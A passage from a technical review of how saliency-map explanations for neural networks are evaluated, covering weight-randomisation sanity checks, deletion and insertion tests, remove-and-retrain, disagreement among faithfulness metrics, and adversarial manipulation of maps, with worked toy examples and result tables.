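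Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much multiplying by the input contributes to the similarity between maps from trained and randomised networks. They randomised an Inception network and computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half as high.

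They also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. The attributions changed whether or not they were multiplied by the input, and their similarity to the originals was typically close to zero. An embedding has no outline that could appear in the map, and adding up its dimensions to get one number per token lets positive and negative values cancel. Integrated gradients can therefore fail a comparison by eye on a photograph but pass on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the map comes from the input.

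The digit's outline in the map may be correct. Relative to a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing whatever the weights are, so the maps of any two networks should agree at those pixels. A visible digit in the map is therefore not evidence that the network recognised it.

### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector uses a fixed formula, with no trained model, to mark where the brightness in an image changes sharply. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that some looked strikingly similar. Most people expect a classifier to use object outlines, so a viewer may accept a picture of edges as an explanation.

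To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network that applies a single filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights to a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{d} w_d\,a_{p-d}$$

where $p$ is the pixel's position, $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, counted from its centre, $w_d$ is the filter's weight at $d$, and $a$ is 1 for a unit whose ReLU is active and 0 for any other. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an area of even brightness, these units all compute the same sum, so they are on or off together and the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

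The same thing happens in a single row of pixels. If the brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and the filter subtracts twice each pixel's value from its right-hand neighbour's, the five sums are −1, −1, 2, −4 and −4. Only the third unit is active, and the gradient is 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0. It is nonzero only at the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

But this map is correct. The small network outputs 2, and small changes to the four pixels away from the edge would not affect that output. Two of the paper's reviewers similarly argued that networks do process edges, so edges in a map may be a faithful explanation. The comparison shows that people can't tell by looking whether a map of edges comes from a model, but it doesn't show that such a map is wrong. The weight test is better evidence because it compares two networks on the same image.

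### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation gives clean pictures even for random networks. For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the network applies eight filters to it: (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 1), (2, −1) and their opposites. The four opposites give negative sums on this patch, so their ReLUs set their outputs to zero. The four filters that remain active all point roughly towards the patch.

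The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the layer above. Guided backpropagation leaves out those with a negative weight there. For two classes with opposite weights, the results are:

| | Class A (weights 1, −1, −1, 1) | Class B (weights −1, 1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |

The gradients for the two classes are opposites, and neither resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation gives both classes a result close to the patch's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. With more filters, the second number averages out and only the patch remains. Nie and colleagues proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

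Convolutional networks need few filters for this because each filter covers only a small patch of the image. About 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough for a close match. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The first layer's filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The fully connected layers have little influence. In VGG-16, the maps looked almost the same whether these layers had trained or random weights. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues imperceptibly changed a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation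 map hardly changed.

Guided backpropagation's maps depend on what the convolutional layers let through, so calling the method independent of the model is an exaggeration. But the maps contain little information about how the network chooses between classes.

### How relevance rules lose the class

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation have a similar fault for a different reason. They pass on only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues showed that this mixes the relevance at every layer until its starting point no longer matters. Suppose a network has two units in each layer, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. All the relevance starts in the left unit for class A and in the right unit for class B. With each layer the relevance passes through, the difference between the two classes shrinks to a third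 of what it was.

| Layers passed | Class A (left / right) | Class B (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 | 67% / 33% | 33% / 67% |
| 2 | 56% / 44% | 44% / 56% |
| 3 | 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% |

After three layers, the two explanations are nearly the same. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same direction. The top layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

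To test this in practice, Sixt and colleagues computed maps for 200 ImageNet images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, once for the correct class and once for a random one. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods with this problem, and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. Maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on a photograph that contained both animals. DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule that passed, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. The basic LRP rule did not converge either, because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

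Mixing rules only partly solved the problem. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a positive rule in the layers below them, VGG-16's maps changed when the weights were random. But mostly the brightness of each region changed, while the details within it stayed the same.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) trace both faults to the same cause. Guided backpropagation and the positive relevance rules discard negative terms, which makes the map more like the input. They prove this for random networks with one hidden layer, under weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues needed. They suggest reading such a map as the part of the input that the network uses, rather than as a score for each pixel. That reading is reasonable for a trained network that filters out the background. But these methods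 also reproduce the image for a random network, which makes no sensible decisions, so a clear map doesn't show that its contents affected the answer.

### Noise and networks that hardly change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a map should depend on the weights but object to using the weight test to rank methods. Several of them introduced LRP in 2015, so they had a stake in the question, but their arguments can be checked independently.

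They first point out that a method could pass by returning random noise. Its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated, and their expected SSIM would be no higher than about

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps and $C_2$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With variances of 0.04 and a constant of 0.0009, this is 0.01, an excellent score. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they score well partly for this reason. Of two methods that pass, the one with the lower similarity may simply have the noisier maps.

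They also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no top layer can use it, so a faithful map has to leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. Under random weights with an average of zero, the chance that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3 per cent.

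ResNets show the problem most clearly because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with the originals. The network behaved much as before, and a good explanation should reflect that.

Binder and colleagues blurred the regions with the highest attributions in 1,000 images and measured how much the confidence of three networks fell. Blurring the regions from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered confidence more than blurring those from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking was almost the reverse of the one from the weight test. The result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation explains the classification, because a picture of the object's edges is a good guide to which regions to blur even if it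 is the same for every class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring also produces unrealistic inputs. They conclude that researchers should use the weight test only to decide whether randomisation affects the map at all.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from random and trained networks to the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and many ImageNet photographs show a single object in the centre. A random network may highlight that object because nothing else is there, and the trained network should highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method works.

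They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map does not show everything in the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy on this task.

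On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the weight test. Its maps and the raw gradient's both highlighted only the relevant object and differed clearly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

That conclusion goes too far, because the experiments compare different networks rather than different classes in one network. A network whose task doesn't require recognising the baboon can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers, and Nie and colleagues' theory predicts that guided backpropagation would then omit it too. A network that has to recognise both objects can't discard either, and its maps for the two classes are nearly the same. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from examples. Their results do show that a failure on single-object images isn't enough to reject a method for every task.

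### Repairing the test, or the maps

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test. The smoothed version averages explanations over several noisy samples before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise on the similarity. The efficient version randomises all the weights at once and measures whether the map has become more complex, meaning its values are more disordered, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. In the experiments of an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), both versions gave more reliable results than the original test.

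The efficient version uses no similarity measure, so it avoids the problem of noise lowering the SSIM. But it assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a random network's. If a trained network depends on many scattered pixels, its correct map would already be complex. The smoothed version keeps the original comparison, so it still doesn't show whether a map stayed the same because the method is bad or because the network hardly changed.

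Changing the maps can also make existing methods pass both tests. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class, let the classes compete for each pixel, and remove from a class's map the pixels it loses. This addresses a real fault, since a map that is the same for every class can't explain the choice between them. But for ImageNet it takes 1,000 maps per image, and passing the tests mainly confirms that the maps now differ. A reviewer of the original tests had already warned that optimising for them wouldn't bring much more progress, because they can identify only bad explanations.

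### How to interpret a failure or a pass

If a map stays similar after the network's weights are randomised, this is evidence against the method only if the network's output has changed. Before blaming the method, one should compare the logits before and after randomisation, keep the signs of the attributions when comparing maps and, for integrated gradients, repeat the comparison without the input factor. If the logits are unrelated and the maps still match, the method is unsuitable for explaining how the network reached its answer. Noise cannot explain the match, because it makes maps less similar.

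Comparing the maps for two classes that both appear in one photograph is often a better test. It leaves the trained network unchanged, so the objection about unrealistic networks doesn't apply. The positive relevance rules and guided backpropagation do badly on this test too, which is stronger evidence against them than the weight test alone. They may still be useful for questions about low-level features. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans, where local signs of Alzheimer's disease may be enough and there is no second object to confuse with the first.

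Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Reversing the sign of every attribution in a correct map would make it wrong everywhere, but it would still pass with the same score. Researchers sometimes treat a pass as proof of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising a new image model greatly changed its maps, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Supporting that claim requires changing those regions and measuring the effect on the output.

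## Testing whether the highlighted features matter to the output

If a saliency map correctly identifies which pixels matter, removing those pixels should change the output more than removing others. Researchers can check this on the trained network without knowing the correct map. But a network needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value, and many disputes about these tests are about which replacement to use.

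### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two most common tests, deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, the tester ranks the features by attribution, replaces them step by step from the highest down, and runs the network after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the output against the share of features replaced. If the map is good, the output falls early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better. The output is usually the probability of the class the network predicted for the intact image. Both tests use only the order of the features, so neither checks the sizes of the attributions.

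The toy function $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$ has an output of 1.5 at (2, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0.5), so $x_1$ goes first. The raw gradient is (0, 0.5), so $x_2$ goes first. With zero as the replacement value, deletion gives:

| Order | Intact | One removed | Both removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients ($x_1$, $x_2$) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
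| Raw gradient ($x_2$, $x_1$) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 |

Each removal covers half of the horizontal axis, so the first area is 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5)/2 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.625. Integrated gradients scores better because it identifies the saturated feature.

But integrated gradients wins only because the replacement is zero. If the tester replaces $x_1$ with 1 instead, the output doesn't change. The order from integrated gradients then gives 1.5, 1.5 and 1, with an area of 1.375, while the raw gradient's order gives 1.5, 1 and 1, with an area of 1.125, so the raw gradient wins. Deletion with zeros and a zero baseline both treat zero as the absence of a feature, so the test can't show whether zero was a sensible baseline.

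For the toy function, the insertion test adds no information beyond the deletion test, because when features contribute separately, the two areas for any order add up to the output for the original input plus the output with every feature replaced, which is 1.5 here. The two tests can disagree when features overlap. Suppose a network's output is $\max(a, b) + 0.4\,c$, where $a$ and $b$ are a cat's two eyes, either of which is enough, and $c$ is an ear. All three are 1 in the photograph and 0 when removed.

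| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| eye, eye, ear | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| eye, ear, eye | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| ear, eye, eye | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The order with the best insertion area has the worst deletion area, because a map scores well on deletion by ranking every copy of the evidence first, whereas a good insertion score requires one copy followed by something new.

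*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar conflict on real photographs, where sharp maps tend to do better at deletion and more spread-out maps at insertion. It favors deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image.

### A test on sign-language photographs

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. To find out whether its predictions depended on the hand or the background, they ran both tests on 200 photographs, with a random order for comparison.

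| Order | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions matter more than average. But any map that finds the hand would probably beat a random order, even a map for the wrong sign. In five photographs that the network misclassified, the Grad-CAM maps for the correct and predicted signs fell on the same hand. The areas therefore support the claim that the network uses the hand, but they are weaker evidence of which fingers it uses.

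The random scores also suggest that the two tests used different replacement values. Removing a random 30 per cent of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random 70 per cent, so the two random scores should be about equal if both tests use the same replacement. In Poolpol and colleagues' study of breast MRI scans, they were 0.512 and 0.505. Ahmed and Syfullah mention only a blurred image, but their scores of 0.211 and 0.605 would be hard to explain if both tests had used it. The usual convention, which goes back to RISE, is to replace deleted pixels with black and insert pixels into a blurred copy.

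In a third test, Ahmed and Syfullah multiplied each photograph by its map. The network's confidence fell by 97 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and by 54 per cent with Grad-CAM. They think this suggests that the tighter Grad-CAM++ maps leave out context the network needs. That may be true, but tighter maps also black out more of the photograph. A map with the maximum value everywhere would cause no drop in confidence, so this measure favours large maps.

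### What to put in place of a removed feature

The replacement value can change which method scores best, even for a linear model. In the earlier example of two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, setting $x_1 = 100{,}000$ to zero lowers $C$ by 105,000, while setting $x_2 = 1{,}000$ to zero lowers it by 10,000. If the tester adds equal amounts of noise to both inputs instead, the noise in $x_2$ changes $C$ almost ten times as much as the noise in $x_1$. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved which methods are best for deletion on linear models. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are best when features are set to zero, and the raw gradient and SmoothGrad are best when uniform noise is added.

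They also scored more than 15 methods on an ImageNet classifier with different replacements, including noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this stability is misleading because 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. A method scores well on insertion if it quickly turns a strange image into a normal one, whatever the replacement.

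An ideal replacement would remove the information and still leave a realistic image. None of the standard replacements Picard and colleagues tried did both. With most of them, the network confidently named a class even when the whole image consisted of replacement values. Picard and colleagues propose optimising an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, and using that image as the replacement. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic, but doesn't eliminate it.

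In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues compared three fixed replacements with attention masking, which leaves a patch out of a transformer's attention calculation and so needs no replacement value. The deletion areas were:

| Order | Black | Image's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
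| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the test hardly distinguishes a good map from a random one. The "black" value was far below anything in the scans, so a few patches in any position were probably enough to ruin the prediction. All the areas are close to one third, the value expected from guessing among three classes. With attention masking, the best maps are far apart from the random order, which makes it the better choice for transformers, although a network that wasn't trained on scans with missing patches may still give odd predictions for them.

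The ranking also depended on how much of the curve was included. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied over the full curve. Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30 per cent of the removals (0.110 against 0.117), but the confidence intervals overlapped. The early part is more useful to someone who cares only about the brightest regions, because the full area also depends on how the map ranks thousands of unimportant pixels.

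Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from its class-specific maps, so Poolpol and colleagues rank class-specific maps separately from maps that are the same for every class, such as plain attention weights.

### Retraining after removal

Most objections to deletion are based on the fact that the altered images are unlike anything the network saw in training. The output may fall because information is missing or merely because the input is strange. To measure this effect, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

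Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map of pixel importance for every training and test image. It replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, then trains a network from scratch on the altered dataset. A better map should lower the new network's accuracy more. They compared 18 versions of the explanation methods on three image collections and trained five networks for each altered dataset.

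The raw gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Adding SmoothGrad didn't help. VarGrad did far better than a random order, as did a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

The basic methods probably failed partly because the test ranks strong negative attributions at the bottom. Squaring the attributions, without any averaging, moved the strong negative ones near the top and lifted the methods slightly above random, so the original ranking had apparently left important evidence against the class in the image. Some of the remaining failure may be because the basic methods removed scattered pixels, whose neighbours contain much the same information, while VarGrad and the squared version tended to remove whole objects.

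The success of VarGrad is also a reason to doubt that ROAR measures faithfulness, because VarGrad ignores features with a constant gradient. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. This matters even in the artificial example they use to justify the test. Each data point has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

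where the label depends only on the sign of $z$, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise. The vector $a$ is zero for 12 of the features, so these carry no information about the label. A ranking that puts them first should be the worst possible. Without retraining, however, removing them quickly lowers the accuracy of a linear model. With retraining, the accuracy holds until the four informative features start to go.

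The fitted model uses the 12 features to cancel the shared noise, so it does depend on them, although Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result. A new model trained without those features can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. Retraining therefore measures whether the remaining data still contain enough information to predict the answer. Deletion without retraining measures whether this particular model needs the removed features, which is what someone explaining an existing model wants to know, even though the strange inputs make it harder to determine.

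### When the shape of the hole gives the answer away

Another flaw in ROAR is that the position of the removed pixels can reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network then learns to use the position of the blank area and classifies every image correctly. Because the accuracy doesn't fall, the good map gets a bad score.

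They express this with mutual information $I$, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side of the equation limits the accuracy of the retrained network. In the example, the remaining pixels reveal only the position of the hole, so the first term is 0. The mask fully reveals the side, so the second term is 1 bit. If the hole is visible in the altered image, the mask adds no further information and the last term is 0. The total is then 1 bit, and the network can be perfectly accurate. If the replacement hides the hole completely, the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0, as it should be for a perfect map.

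The masks alone can reveal much about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the masks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for one that saw the full images. This may also help explain why some methods did worse than random masking in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

Rong and colleagues made removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours had a weight of one sixth, and each diagonal neighbour one twelfth. They then ranked eight methods twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. When they filled the pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the network, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01.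 SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients came last of four variants in one ranking and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and the same method came first in both rankings.

Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. The version without retraining, called ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds per method instead of 65 minutes. It also tests the original network, so it is usually a better choice than ROAR for explaining an existing model. Filling from neighbours is less suitable for tabular data, where a neighbouring column may be unrelated to the missing one.

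*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a compromise called Eval-X, which trains one network on images with randomly masked pixels and uses it to test every map. Random masks don't depend on the class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from them, but it is still a substitute for the model being explained.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAD scores, like ROAR scores, can change when a finished map is processed without using the model. Such processing can't add information about the model, so a better score afterwards doesn't mean the explanation is more faithful.

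### Maps made to score well

If a small deletion area and a large insertion area define a good map, one can optimise them directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this by training a second network that takes the activations of the network being explained as input and outputs a map. During training, they choose random values of $k$, keep only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and reward the map if the original network still gives a high probability to the class it originally predicted. This reward, averaged over all $k$, is the insertion area.

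On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher is better:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Optimised map | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

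The optimised maps ranked first on three of the four networks and fifth of nine methods on VGG-16. The other methods' rankings varied between networks. Grad-CAM++ ranked above integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but below it on the other two, so a comparison on one architecture is a poor guide to another. On ConvNeXt, the optimised map's score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466 depending on the replacement, but it ranked above integrated gradients and RISE each time.

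A high score is weaker evidence that a map's highlighted features matter if the map was trained to achieve that score. Training used zeros, blur and noise, the same kinds of replacement as the tests. The optimiser may also find pixels that make the network confident when the rest of the image is blank, even though the network relies on other evidence in the complete photograph. Where the optimised maps score highest, they show that the other methods fall short of the best possible score by at least the difference in scores. They don't show this on VGG-16, where RISE and three other methods scored higher.

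*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that searches each image separately. It divides the image into regions, runs the model on many random selections of $k$ regions, and samples more often from those that score well. As the example with the cat's eyes would suggest, improving the insertion score can worsen the deletion score. On one classifier, starting an existing search method from TRACE's selection raised the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685 but also raised the deletion area from 0.046 to 0.072.

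They also used TRACE to correct image-and-text models that had given wrong answers about a picture. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 94 per cent of the errors for one model and 96 per cent for another, compared with about 70 per cent for two earlier methods. This is a useful repair if the correct answer is known, but it is less convincing as an explanation, because a search through many masked images may find one that corrects the answer without identifying what caused the original error.

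### When the metrics disagree

Different measures often favour different methods on the same model. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared methods on a vision transformer with 565 photographs. The first two columns below give the share of attribution inside an outline of the object and the share of images in which the map's brightest point is inside that outline. The last two give the results of removal tests.

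| Method | Inside outline (higher is better) | Brightest point (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 4.45 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 4.58 |
| The paper's new method | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 5.11 |

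A different method scores best in each column. The paper chose the settings of its new method by comparing maps with outlines, and the method does best on that comparison. KernelSHAP leads its column because it gives every pixel in a region the same value, so it scores a hit if any part of its brightest region touches the object. Agreement with an outline is not evidence that a map is faithful to the network, since the network may use the background.

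Disagreement among measures designed to test faithfulness is more troubling. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that read documents, found that five such measures agreed strongly but that infidelity correlated with none of the other measures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that its new measure had moderate rank correlations with two older ones, faithfulness correlation (0.452) and infidelity (0.433).

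Infidelity differs from the removal tests because it checks the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It perturbs the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the change that the attributions $\phi$ predict with the actual change:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The measure's result depends on the size of the perturbations. At (2, 1), the toy function's gradient is (0, 0.5), while the average slopes on the way from (0, 0) are (0.5, 0.5). If $x_1$ changes by 0.1, the output stays the same, so the gradient's prediction is exact and the average slopes are wrong by 0.05. If $x_1$ falls by 2, the output falls by 1, so the average slopes are exactly right and the gradient is wrong by 1. Either explanation can therefore score better on the same measure, because the gradient describes small changes near the input and the average slopes describe the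 full change from (0, 0).

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity can also conflict with two measures for short lists of features. Sufficiency is how much the output falls if only the listed features remain, and comprehensiveness is how much it falls if they are removed. In the cat example, the score falls from 1.4 to 1 if only one eye remains and to 0.4 if only the ear remains, so the eye is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing one eye doesn't change the score, while removing the ear lowers it by 0.4, so the ear is better by comprehensiveness.

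Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures and where they disagree. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) goes further and ranks methods across several settings. A combined ranking is less sensitive to one odd choice of replacement, but it combines results that measure different things. A method can therefore rank first overall without being the best for any particular use.

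Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the way an explanation will be used should determine how it is tested. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant sees only a few reasons, so testing a short list makes more sense than measuring the area under a curve covering every feature. The tester still has to decide what to compare the applicant with. Replacing a rejected applicant's income with that of a typical approved applicant tests whether low income counted against the rejected applicant, while replacing it with zero tests a situation that hardly any applicant is in.

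## Testing whether a map is stable and hard to manipulate

A saliency map can do well in a removal test on one photograph, yet a visually identical copy of the photograph may get a very different map. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) require a map to stay nearly the same when a small change to the input doesn't affect the decision. They also require it to be unaffected by transformations that don't affect the network's output, such as adding a constant to every pixel. Anyone who relies on another company's model also faces the risk that the developer trained it to produce innocent-looking maps.

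### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly. They altered each photograph in 300 small steps to move its map as far as possible from the original, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They kept only versions with the same predicted class. For one photograph of a truck, the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck with all three methods they used: the raw gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

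Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random changes by randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8. For all three methods, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, though the overall shape of the maps changed little. A highlighted region can therefore survive ordinary noise, but a list of the most important single pixels is unreliable even without an attacker.

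Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could produce almost any map they wanted. They searched for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the map they wanted, $p$ the network's output, and $\gamma$ the weight given to keeping the output constant. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the map of a cat. They tested 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Every image kept its class, and the vector of probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

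### Why the gradient changes so much

The toy function $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$ shows the cause. At (0.99, 1) the output is 1.49 and the gradient is (1, 0.5). At (1.01, 1) the output is 1.5 and the gradient is (0, 0.5). The output has hardly changed, but the ReLU has switched off, which removes the first feature from the map. A deep network contains a huge number of ReLUs that can switch on or off in this way.

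High-resolution images make the problem worse. For a single unit $g(w\cdot x)$, Ghorbani and colleagues calculate that a change $\delta$ alters each attribution by the fraction

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta$$

An attacker can raise or lower every input by $\epsilon$, matching the sign of its weight. If the $d$ weights have equal magnitude and their squares sum to 1, $w\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. That is $28\epsilon$ for a 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit and $388\epsilon$ for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, so the same invisible change per pixel has 14 times the effect. The small CIFAR-10 pictures were indeed harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

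This calculation is only part of the explanation, because with a single unit every attribution changes by the same factor and the map looks the same once rescaled. The pattern changes only if units with different weights gain or lose influence relative to each other.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient while the output stays constant. They proved a limit on this turn for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

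$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

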